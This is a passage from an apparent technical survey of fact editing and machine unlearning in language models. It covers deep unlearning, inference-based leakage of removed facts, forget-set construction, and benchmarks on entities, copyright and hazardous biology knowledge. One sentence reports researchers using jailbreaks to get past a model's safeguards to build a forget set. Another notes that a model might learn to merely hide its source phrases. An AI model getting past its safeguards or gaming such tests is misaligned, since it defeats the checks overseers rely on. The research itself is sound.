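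A response counted as a success only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On estimates and questions about consequences, it did nearly as well as models trained on documents about each fact, except for events after its training data ended. It backed down more easily than those models when the user challenged it, but it kept more of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

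Sutradhar and Roger then added a training stage that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. The success rate rose in several tests but became harder to interpret, because the model might simply have learned to leave out phrases such as "the provided facts state". They separately checked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's activations. These words appeared about as rarely when the marked place held a false fact as when it held a true one. This makes hidden rejection less likely, but a model could reject a fact without activating those particular words.

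### Checks for an edited fact

Each of the following checks excludes a particular way of passing an edit test without having learned the fact.

| Check | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
| Let the model write until it stops, after ordinary instructions | A score that depends on supplied words or on cutting the answer short |
| Add "not" to the prompt, and ask whether the statement is true | A fixed link between the subject's name and the new answer |
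| Ask about each fact without the passage that taught it | Recitation of the passage as a block |
| Read the model's written reasoning | A correct first answer that the reasoning goes on to reject |
| Set a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it, and keep the solution out of the training text | Repetition of memorised statements |
| Say that the fact may be false, and argue against it | Agreement that lasts only until someone objects |
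| Repeat the tests after the last edit in a series | An early edit that later ones have erased |

Facts that a model learned in ordinary training can also fail some of these checks, especially those involving negation and sustained argument. A developer should therefore run the same checks on a sample of such facts and judge the edit by how closely its results match theirs.

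## Removing a fact that other facts imply

Changing a fact requires accounting for its consequences. Removing one also requires accounting for the facts that imply it, because a model that can no longer state the removed fact may still retain those others. For example, the Space Needle's link to the 1962 World's Fair can reveal which city it is in.

*Breaking Chains* (2024) tested removals with MQuAKE's chained questions. These can show whether a model still uses the removed fact as a step in longer reasoning, but not whether it can infer that fact from other facts. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), newer removal benchmarks with multi-step questions still focus mainly on chains.

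### A stricter condition for removal

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, proposed a standard that they call deep unlearning. Let *K* be the facts a model had, *U* the facts it has lost, and *R* a set of rules. Cn with the subscript *R* is the deductive closure under those rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if

$$k \notin \mathrm{Cn}_R(K \setminus U)$$

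In words, *k* is not among the remaining facts and does not follow from them. If the model has lost *k* but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is only superficial.

The example comes from an invented family. The target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also has the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. One of the rules is that if A's husband is B's father, then B is A's child. Anyone who gets both facts from the model can therefore derive the target, so one of those two facts must be removed too.

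Removing either fact is enough, and there is no logical reason to prefer one. AGM leaves the same kind of choice to its selection function. If the request came from Camila, a developer might remove the marriage, because the other fact is about two people who didn't request a removal. A developer who wanted to keep family trees intact might choose differently.

Wu and colleagues call a set of removals minimal if it achieves deep unlearning and no smaller part of it would. Minimal sets can differ in size. Suppose the model also has the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila, and a rule allows it to infer Camila's husband from that. There are then two minimal sets:

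- the target and Wyatt's father
- the target, Camila's husband and Xavier's wife.

Which facts must be removed along with the target depends on the rules. The rule about husbands and fathers doesn't always hold, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. If the rules had allowed for stepchildren, removing the target alone might have been enough.

### Recall and accuracy

To score a method, Wu and colleagues compare what the model lost with every minimal set *M* and use the one that it covers best, *M*∗:

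$$\text{recall} = \max_{M} \frac{|U \cap M|}{|M|} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus M_*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus M_*|}$$

Recall is the share of the best-covered set that the model has lost, and accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that it has kept.

Suppose the model has the four family facts above and six unrelated ones, and a method removes the target, Camila's husband and one unrelated fact. It has removed half of the first minimal set and two thirds of the second, so recall is 67%. Seven facts lie outside the second set and six of them survive, so accuracy is 86%. Yet the removal has failed, because the model can still deduce Camila's husband from Xavier's wife, and then the target from Camila's husband.

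At any recall below 100%, even 80%, the target fact is still fully derivable, because a set of removals that blocks every derivation must contain a minimal set and would therefore score 100%. Recall measures how much of the necessary removal a method has done.

Finding the best-covered set can be NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues generate minimal sets at random. Their program lists every combination of facts that implies the target and deletes one fact from each. It repeats this for each deleted fact, in case that fact can be derived too, and then restores any unnecessary deletions. Repeated runs found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. The program can miss sets, so the reported recall may be somewhat too low.

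### Removing one fact from an invented family

Wu and colleagues created 100 fictitious people with 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about family relationships. They trained four models on the facts, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target answer less likely.
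- NPO does the same, but limits how far the model can move from its original state.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.
- Who's Harry Potter also trains such a copy, and lowers the probability of words that the copy favours more than the original does.

Each method has a setting that controls how much it removes, and removing more does more damage. The table shows the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 80%.

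| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

No method reached 80% on both scores with any model. Removing one fact could require removing more than ten, but even in the best result in the table, the model lost 23% of the facts it should have kept, or about 160 facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, they kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

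The methods trained only on the target fact, with no list of premises to remove and no retain set to protect other facts. The experiment therefore shows that suppressing a fact doesn't reliably remove the right premises. A developer who had identified those premises might still be able to remove them.

### Replacing the rules with a judge

Facts about the real world are rarely linked by exact rules. A reader told that someone oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions could guess that this person is the chief executive, although none of these facts proves it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the rules with a graph of facts, weighted by the model's confidence in them, and uses a second model to try to infer the target fact from the graph.

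To build the graph, a program starts from the target's subject and prompts the unlearned model with possible facts, using entities and relations from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph drawn largely from Wikipedia. For each fact, the model assigns a probability to "yes", "no" and "unknown". The program keeps the fact if "yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers. It then repeats the process from each new entity and keeps the paths of up to three facts that reach the target's object.

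The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, sees only these facts and their entropies. It rates from 0 to 5 how well they support the target, with 3 or more meaning that someone could reasonably infer it. If *f* is the rating before unlearning and *f*′ the rating afterwards, the score over *N* targets is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f_i - f'_i}{f_i}$$

A fall from 5 to 3 gives a score of 0.4. A score of 1 means the judge can no longer infer any target, and a negative score means the targets have become easier to infer. For comparison, Wei and colleagues computed the score with the target triple as the judge's only evidence, as in an ordinary test of removal.

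They used five methods to remove 200 facts from each of two models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained either all the weights or LoRA weights, and wrote the targets as either sentences or questions. In 33 of the 40 resulting settings, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge could see the supporting facts. The table shows five settings. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original model on the forget set and match it on the retain set.

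| Setting | Score from the target alone | Score with supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO, LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Llama 3, NPO, LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama 3, NegGrad+, all weights, questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5, SCRUB, LoRA, sentences | 0.715 | 0.516 | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5, NPO, all weights, questions | 0.794 | 0.705 | 68.3% |

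The percentages can exaggerate the difference. One of the largest drops, 74%, was from 0.027 to 0.007, in a case where the method barely worked by either measure. The highest scores mostly came from runs that also changed many neighbouring answers. Training on questions used the same answer options as the test, so some of its success may only reflect the model becoming less likely to answer yes.

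The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets, but some of its inferences are closer to good guesses than to proofs. In one case, a model had apparently lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge could still infer it because the model linked the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, which owns the building. A property company can employ many architects, so this link only suggests that B+H created Brookfield Place.

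The graph can also contain the model's mistakes. Human raters gave 4 out of 5 to one target because of a chain that placed Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, inside Pineville, a town in that county. The judge missed this chain and gave the target a 1.

For privacy, counting good guesses makes sense, because a good guess may be enough for someone looking for a secret. But the tester must then also estimate how well people could have guessed the target without the model.

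### Cutting the paths that lead to a fact

Suppressing the target can leave its premises in place, so a developer can find the premises before unlearning and put some of them in the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DUMIC. It prompts the original model for facts about the target's subject, then about each entity in the answers, until a path reaches the target's object. It also decodes entities from the model's activations to find ones missing from the answers. Another model checks whether the facts on each path support the target, and DUMIC discards any for which the original model's confidence is too low.

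It then looks for a minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path. If *c*(*t*) is the model's confidence in fact *t*, the chosen set is

$$C_* = \arg\min_{C \text{ breaks every path}} \; \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

Suppose a model has two paths from the Space Needle to Seattle, with these invented confidences:

| Path | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Through the fair | The tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair (0.95) | The fair was held in Seattle (0.80) |
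| Through the museum | The tower stands beside the Museum of Pop Culture (0.60) | The museum is in Seattle (0.90) |

The lowest-weight cut removes the fair's city and the tower's position beside the museum, for a total weight of 1.40. The weights are based on confidence, which only roughly reflects a fact's value. This cut would preserve why the tower was built but remove where a World's Fair took place, and the fair's location might matter more to users.

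Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter novels, with Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. The table shows results for NPO combined with training on a retain set. The path score is 1 if the model gets any fact in the path wrong. Otherwise, it is the relative fall in confidence in the path's weakest fact. These scores are therefore not comparable with those from the judge.

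| Model and forget set | Examples to forget | Path score | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.5, targets and cut | 236 | 0.883 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5, targets and all supporting facts found | 616 | 0.947 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 4, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4, targets and cut | 232 | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |
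| Gemma 4, targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |

For both models and all five unlearning methods, the cut broke or weakened more paths than training on the targets alone. The cut's larger forget set explains only part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues expanded the target-only set for Qwen3.5 to 236 examples, the path score rose from 0.555 to 0.716, still well below the cut's 0.883.

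With every method, the cut also changed more neighbouring answers on Qwen3.5 than target-only training did. On Gemma 4, reasoning scores fell by 3 to 15 points with every method. The search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5 and 158 seconds on Gemma 4. It found no valid path for 4% of the targets on Qwen3.5 and 7% on Gemma 4, although a reference graph built from the novels had paths for all of them. The approach also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen3.5, the average path score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, possibly because the search covered the additional targets less well.

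These scores don't measure whether unlearning removed more supporting facts than necessary. The neighbour test leaves out all of a target's supporting facts, and the path score counts their loss as success. If unlearning destroyed both facts on a path when removing one would have been enough, neither score would count the second loss as damage.

How much other knowledge a removal damages also depends on how the model stores its facts. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models that differ in how entangled the knowledge to forget is with the knowledge to keep, meaning how much internal structure the two share. For the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much of the knowledge to keep as the least entangled models did under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third. The researchers varied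 entanglement by changing how the models were trained, which may have altered other properties too.

A fact's strong connections to other facts don't necessarily protect it from direct suppression. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), the most connected facts were the easiest to recall before unlearning but the least likely to survive a form of gradient ascent, though the correlations after unlearning were weak (−0.14 to −0.25). It may therefore be easy to stop a model from stating a well-connected fact but hard to remove the fact, because so many other facts imply it.

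### When the target follows from public knowledge

Far more than two paths connect the Space Needle to Seattle, including photographs, histories, films and tourist guides. A developer who cut every path would have to remove much of what the model knows about the city. The request itself may be the problem, because removing a fact that anyone can infer from public knowledge, and nothing else, may be impossible.

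Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *UnUnlearning* with an example in which a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, a user can reintroduce it by describing a big, striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model could then no longer reason properly about zebras.

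Even a model retrained from scratch, without any sentence giving the tower's location, could still infer the location from facts about the fair. A model trained only on the retained data, which researchers usually treat as the ideal result, can therefore fail the test for deep unlearning.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace such conflicts to the difference between information in the training data and latent information, which a model derives from patterns across many examples. Developers can delete information from the data before training, but they have no clear way to decide what to delete to stop a model from deriving latent information. For example, deleting copyrighted pictures of Spiderman would not be enough to stop an image model from drawing him, but deleting everything about comics, spiders, red and blue would remove too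 much. Similarly, a model trained on none of a person's data might infer their health from data about similar people and a few details in the prompt.

How a developer should handle a removal request depends on the reason for it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if someone objects to the use of their data without consent, deleting the data may be enough, even if a model can still draw inferences from data that other people agreed to share. If the person wants a fact never to appear in answers, filtering the model's output may be more suitable, though filters are imperfect. Some privacy laws make exceptions for public information. Deep unlearning is the right target only when the aim is to prevent people from working out the fact from the model.

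Database researchers face the same difficulty and have proposed ways to make such requests manageable. In *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) describe a company that deletes an employee's salary band from its records. Everyone else at the same level is in band B4, so the missing value is easy to guess. Deleting the level as well would help, but the employee's team and job title also point to the salary. The pattern of deletions can also reveal information. If the system deletes the team and title only when they predict a high salary, their absence shows that the salary is high.

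One solution is to promise protection only against inferences that use a stated list of rules, as Wu and colleagues do with their 48 rules. A developer can check such a promise, but it doesn't cover inferences outside the list. Chakraborty and colleagues propose reporting that remaining risk separately.

Another option is to limit the number of steps. Wei and colleagues stop at three. Longer chains are usually weaker evidence. If each fact is 90% certain and the facts are independent, a chain of three is 73% certain and a chain of ten only 35%. But a long chain of very reliable facts can still reveal the removed fact, and a limit on length would miss it.

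A developer can also choose how inferable a removed fact may remain. In Wei and colleagues' definition, a removal succeeds if the judge's rating is no higher than a threshold γ. With γ = 2, the judge may find some clues but not enough for a reasonable inference. Chakraborty and colleagues prefer to limit how much the system changes what someone already believed. Suppose a person who knew nothing about the Space Needle thought 32 cities equally likely to be its location, and the facts left in the model raised the probability of Seattle from 1/32 to 1/8. Those facts would have revealed log₂ 4, or 2, of the 5 bits needed to identify the city.

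They suggest that the starting point should be what people could infer before the system stored the deleted value. For a language model, this depends on what the developer counts as one piece of knowledge. If the piece is the triple about Camila's child, the model could already derive it from her marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father before learning it directly, so the developer can leave both premises alone. If the piece is everything about Camila, the model had not yet learned about her marriage, so the developer would also have to stop the model from deriving the triple from those premises.

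## Removing a person, a concept or a subject area

Requests to remove something from a model usually cover more than a single triple. A private person may want to remove all information about themselves, a publisher one article, and a developer a dangerous area of biology. Whoever handles the request has to decide which facts it covers before choosing a method.

### Five sizes of request

| Unit | Example | Request it suits | Who draws the boundary |
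|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | One news article about the Space Needle | A copyright claim | The publisher names the article, but someone must decide whether its facts go too |
| Fact | The tower's location, in any wording | A privacy request about one detail, such as a phone number | The person making the request |
| Entity | Everything about the tower | A request from a person to be removed entirely | The person gives a name, and the developer decides which facts belong to it |
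| Concept | Encryption | A safety request to prevent harmful uses | The developer, who has to separate harmful uses from harmless ones |
| Domain | Biological weapons, or the Harry Potter novels | Removal of a hazardous subject, or a copyright claim over a whole series | Experts on the subject, or the rights holder |

Xu and colleagues formally define two of these sizes, the single statement (which they call an instance) and the domain. They define a domain using a function that assigns every text to one domain. The forget set is every text assigned to the target domain, along with paraphrases of those texts. This function is hard to specify because a text can fit more than one domain. For example, a passage about the 1962 World's Fair could belong to Seattle or to the history of exhibitions, but the function assigns it to only one.

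Entities overlap as well. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, define the target as every triple that has the entity as its subject or object. By this definition, (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) belongs to both the tower and the city, so removing Seattle would also remove the tower's location.

Researchers don't use the names of these units consistently. Yamashita and colleagues call an entity and its triples a "concept", while Xu and colleagues use "concept" as another word for a domain. Xu and colleagues classify the TOFU dataset as a test of instance-level removal, but Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *FAME*, classify it as a test of entity-level removal. A claim that a method works at the "concept level" therefore means little without a definition of "concept".

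Savelli and colleagues point out that privacy requests often cover only some of the facts about an entity. Someone might want their contact details removed but their professional achievements kept. To test this, they invented 1,000 actors and directors in five languages, with 20 facts about each, from film roles to a home address. One version of the dataset puts whole people in the forget set, while the other splits each person's facts between the forget set and the retain set.

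Most research assumes that whoever makes the request also supplies the forget set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, argue that this is unsafe because it makes people send their sensitive information to the company a second time, and because an attacker could list facts about somebody else or hide text in the set that damages the model. They propose that the person give only a name or a short description and the company work out the rest. That suits someone who wants to be removed entirely, but someone who wants their address removed and their career kept would have to give more than a name.

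### TOFU's fictitious authors

Most tests of entity removal build on TOFU, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 authors invented by GPT-4. A developer trains a model on all the authors, then tries to make it forget a few. Since the authors don't exist, everything the model knows about them comes from this training, and the developer can compare the model after forgetting with one trained without the forgotten authors. According to Savelli and colleagues, none of the methods in the original study removed the authors completely without making the model worse.

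The target unit in TOFU is an author, but the training unit is one question with its answer. Ma and colleagues examined the effects of this mismatch in 2025. According to Li and colleagues' summary, many methods still behaved as if the listed examples were the whole target, and the results depended heavily on the quality of the forget set. TOFU can hide this problem because its 20 questions about an author cover nearly everything the model has learned about them, and no list for a real person is that complete.

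A developer can also make the target too broad. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, search a model's activations for features specific to the authors it should forget. They treat each author as a separate target because all TOFU authors share a writing style and question format. If the whole forget set were one target, the search might find features of that format instead of the knowledge to remove. Even a single author is hard to isolate. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest patterns in the background text had about 329 times the energy (a measure of how much the activations vary) of the three strongest patterns left in the forget-set text after removing the background patterns.

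Editing methods again face the problem that separate edits about one subject can conflict. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* explains that when they do, some wordings still bring out the old facts. Its method takes facts about the entity from Wikidata, adds paraphrases, and penalises changes that differ from the average of the others. It needs only tens of prompts per entity.

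### Building a forget set from a name

A forget set drawn from an outside source such as Wikidata can be misaligned with what the model learned, so Yamashita and colleagues get the facts from the model itself. Their method works in four steps:

1. Prompt the original model several times to describe the target, and keep the resulting sentences.
2. Prompt the model for triples about the target, and keep those that the original model confirms.
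3. Turn each triple into a sentence, and train the model to make the part after the entity's name less likely. Then train it in the same way on the full descriptions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that each round finds facts that the earlier rounds missed.

For the tower, step 3 would minimise

$$\log p_\theta(\text{is in Seattle} \mid \text{The Space Needle})$$

The experiment removed 30 real people from a Mistral model, one at a time, and tested the model's knowledge of them in two directions. "Naming" questions test whether the model can identify a person from a description, and "fact" questions test whether it can give a fact about a named person. The table includes only questions that the original model answered correctly, so every score was 100% before removal. All the rows use gradient ascent.

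| Forget set | Target: naming | Target: facts | Other people: naming | Other people: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| The model's own descriptions | 0% | 0% | 17.0% | 33.1% |
| The model's own triples | 80.1% | 23.9% | 83.5% | 95.9% |
| Descriptions and triples | 0% | 0% | 69.8% | 84.0% |
| Descriptions and triples, prompted by relation | 0% | 0% | 74.2% | 89.1% |

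Training on descriptions removed the person but also damaged most facts about other people. Training on triples did far less damage to those facts, but the model could still name the person from a description. Combining the two did well at both removing the person and preserving facts about others, so the advantage over Wikipedia text comes only partly from using the model's own words.

The ordinary prompts found 38% of the facts that the model knew about each person, yet the model lost all the facts in the test, so in this case the effect of training spread beyond the listed facts. Prompting separately for each type of relation, such as birthplace or employer, raised coverage to 88% and did less damage to the model's knowledge of other people. The list of relations came from ParaRel, which also supplied wordings for the test, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of facts.

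Li and colleagues instead build a graph from the model's answers. Their program prompts the model about a person ten times and keeps the names, works and events that recur in at least a fifth of the answers. It then prompts the model about the person paired with each of these items, and records which items come up together. Finally, it follows the stronger links and has the model turn each linked pair into a question whose answer is the person. For Taylor Swift, one question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. Similar questions about neighbours, such as Ed Sheeran, go into a set of facts to keep.

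They compared this forget set with three others by training a Llama 2 model on each with NPO. The table shows results averaged over eight famous people. The first two score columns measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer.

| Source of the forget set | Questions about the target | Questions about neighbours | General quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 67.8% | 69.0% | 40.6% |
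| Questions by GPT-4 from Wikipedia passages | 64.0% | 65.1% | 40.5% |
| Questions by GPT-4o from each Wikipedia paragraph | 36.9% | 45.3% | 15.3% |
| The model's own questions, without a graph | 68.4% | 67.9% | 46.6% |
| The model's memory graph | 33.0% | 40.4% | 16.6% |

Using the graph removed the most knowledge of the target, but the score on neighbours fell by 29 points and the score on general quiz questions fell by more than half. Li and colleagues say overall utility was preserved, which is hard to reconcile with the quiz result. Using the graph with gradient ascent confined the removal to the target better, as the model lost 14 points on the target and 5 on neighbours, but the quiz score still fell to 29.6%.

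On TOFU, using the benchmark's own questions removed more than using the graph. With NPO, the overlap with the correct answers fell from 95% to 3% with TOFU's questions, 25% with the graph and 49% with the model's own questions. TOFU's questions had an advantage because the test covers the same material. They also reduced the model's usefulness the most, from 0.63 to 0.30, compared with 0.39 for the graph and 0.57 for the model's own questions.

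Li and colleagues also varied the share of true statements in the graph's forget set from 0% to 100%, and the results barely changed. One possible reason is that the answer to every question is the target's name, so even a false question trains the model not to produce the name. This is convenient for removing a whole person, but it suggests that the method suppresses the name more than the individual facts, which would make it a poor choice for removing only some of the facts.

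The two studies used different models, people and tests, so their scores don't show whether triples or graphs are better. Wider coverage helped in both. In the study by Yamashita and colleagues, it reduced the damage to the model's knowledge of other people, and in the study by Li and colleagues, it made the removal more complete.

Xu and colleagues first have the model list points about a domain, such as characters and concepts, and write passages about them. They then use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, to bring out material that ordinary prompts miss. The program stops when new passages add little variety. For Harry Potter, this produced a forget set that was half the size of earlier ones but more varied.

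### Facts on both sides of the boundary

A copyright claim covers a document, but other documents may contain the same facts. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a newspaper report about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. A developer who removes the report should remove its wording but keep the fact that the earthquake happened.

The DUSK benchmark tests whether a model can forget one document but keep the facts that other documents share with it. It uses five documents about 120 invented professors, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a timeline. Every document describes the same 60 professors plus 12 who appear nowhere else. When one document is removed, the model should lose that document's wording and its 12 unique professors but keep the 60 shared ones. The table shows how much a Llama 3 model's answers overlapped with the correct ones,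 and the model's average score on six general tests.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

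All nine methods that Jeung and colleagues tested lowered both scores, to between 24.3 and 55.1 on unique facts and between 33.5 and 74.0 on shared facts. Most methods also greatly reduced the model's ability to reproduce the document's wording. The retrained model lacks the unique facts but has the shared ones, so separating the two is possible. But the removed document contains both kinds of fact, and training against its text weakens both. Adding ordinary training on the other four documents, which repeat all the shared facts, didn't solve the problem. General tests would have missed most of the loss of shared facts.

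Whether a method passes also depends on what the copyright claim covers. Jeung and colleagues contrast DUSK with MUSE, which requires a model to lose both the wording and the knowledge in the removed documents, and with CoTAEval, which requires it to lose only the wording and keep the knowledge. A model that could no longer reproduce an article but still knew a fact reported only there would fail MUSE and DUSK but pass CoTAEval.

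### One concept with harmful and harmless uses

With hazardous knowledge, the boundary can run through a single concept. The same understanding of encryption can protect medical records or hide a crime. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, collected harmful prompts and answers on 68 such concepts and had GPT-5 write a harmless counterpart for each, which gave 2,583 pairs. They trained models on both halves and then tried to remove the harmful one. Their main score is

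$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on harmless questions} - \text{harmfulness on harmful questions}$$

Another model rates how harmful the answers to the harmful questions are and how helpful the answers to the other questions are. A model scores about zero if it is useless on every question, or if it is as harmful on the harmful questions as it is helpful on the others.

A Llama 3.1 model had a separation score of −0.06 before unlearning. RMU, the best of the four methods, raised this to 0.31, but a model trained only on the harmless half scored 0.62. Gradient ascent cut harmfulness from 0.65 to 0.08 but also cut helpfulness from 0.59 to 0.22. In the Qwen family, separation after RMU rose from 0.26 to 0.53 as model size increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Separation also rose with size in the original Qwen models, which had never been trained on the pairs, from 0.22 to 0.38.

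The concept and the model mattered more than the method. All four methods separated the uses of encryption and social engineering well in Llama but did badly on automation. In the smallest Qwen model, however, automation was among the three concepts that three of the methods separated best. A boundary that holds for one concept or model may therefore not hold for another.

These scores measure behaviour, and a model can behave well without losing any knowledge. Kale and Harris trained Llama to refuse the harmful prompts, and it scored 0.43, higher than with any unlearning method, but they caution that this doesn't test whether the ability is gone. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a method could also separate the two by style. The benchmark leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism.

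### How the damage fades with distance

Tests of removal usually compare the target with a broad set of unrelated questions and skip the topics in between. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measures those topics, starting from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A language model identified 584 topics in these questions. For each topic, a search program ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity, and the language model wrote five questions about each article. Removing duplicates left 352,961 questions.

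If *c* is a removed topic, *c*′ is another topic at distance *x* from it, and *U* is a model's accuracy, the ripple effect at that distance is the average loss

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\text{original}, c') - U(\text{unlearned}, c') \;\big|\; d(c, c') = x\,\big]$$

Eight unlearning methods, tested on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, all reduced accuracy most near the removed topics. With nearly all of them, accuracy recovered as the distance from those topics grew. The recovery was smooth with ELM, which trains a model using the model's own estimate of whether a text belongs to the topic. Gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set caused steep losses at all distances, as did TAR, a method designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. Earlier tests of the same models on a broad knowledge exam had shown only small losses.

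ELM's curve was nearly the same in four families of models, as was RMU's in the two families where Rinberg and colleagues tested it. But the curve did depend on when training stopped. RMU's accuracy fell steadily through eight saved versions of the model, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered.

Accuracy fell much more on the WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about their nearest neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of the underlying topic. Another possible reason is that the WMDP-Bio questions cover hazardous details, while the new questions come from public encyclopedia articles. A developer would want to keep some of the knowledge in those articles. For example, the closest article to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about turning anthrax into a weapon, which a developer would probably want removed, but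 another close neighbour is about the bacterium, which doctors need to know about.

The measure of distance is also rough. The seven articles closest to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, include ones about an album, a food dye and the colour orange. When one article was close and the other distant, people agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. But the unlearned models had lost biosecurity as a whole, not one topic at a time, so an article far from one removed topic could be close to another, which would make the losses seem to spread further than they do.

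### The same records at four levels of request

The studies above vary the content to be removed along with the size of the request, so they don't isolate the effect of size. Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained a medical model on chest X-rays and reports from 64 patients, whom they grouped into eight invented institutions. Each patient had several imaging studies, and each report had sections, such as the findings.

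They then kept the set of report sections to remove the same and changed only the level of the request. A section-level request contained the sections alone, a study-level request added the study's identifier, a patient-level request also added the patient's, and an institution-level request also added the institution's. The table gives accuracy scores for the model's answers at the narrowest and broadest levels. It compares four existing methods with CHIP, the researchers' own method, which removes what distinguishes a record from similar records that should stay.

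| Level of the request | Removed content, existing methods | Kept content, existing methods | Removed content, CHIP | Kept content, CHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 48.9–52.3 | 54.2–56.5 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| Institution | 42.2–44.7 | 47.5–53.8 | 38.6 | 53.2 |

With the existing methods, broadening the request lowered the range of scores by about 7 points on the removed content and by 3 to 7 on the kept content. CHIP's scores fell by 8 points on the removed content and 2 on the kept content. The same sections were therefore easier to remove as part of a larger unit, but removing them that way did somewhat more damage to the records that should have stayed.

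The figures for institutions are identical to those in the study's main test, where the removed records differed between levels, so the experiment may be less controlled than described. In the main test, the researchers tuned every method so that its score on kept content fell between about 45 and 60, which limits what that score can show. A model retrained without the removed institutions scored 19.1 on the removed content and 97.6 on the kept content. It did far better on both than any unlearning method.

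Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the removed sections by adding the names of the institution, patient and study to the prompt. Models that had unlearned only sections or studies scored 36 to 47 on this test, while those that had unlearned patients or institutions scored 33 to 41. A developer asked to remove one section of a report may therefore need to include the patient's and institution's identifiers in the forget set, and then check what the model retains about the patient's other records.

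## How the verdict on a removal depends on the test

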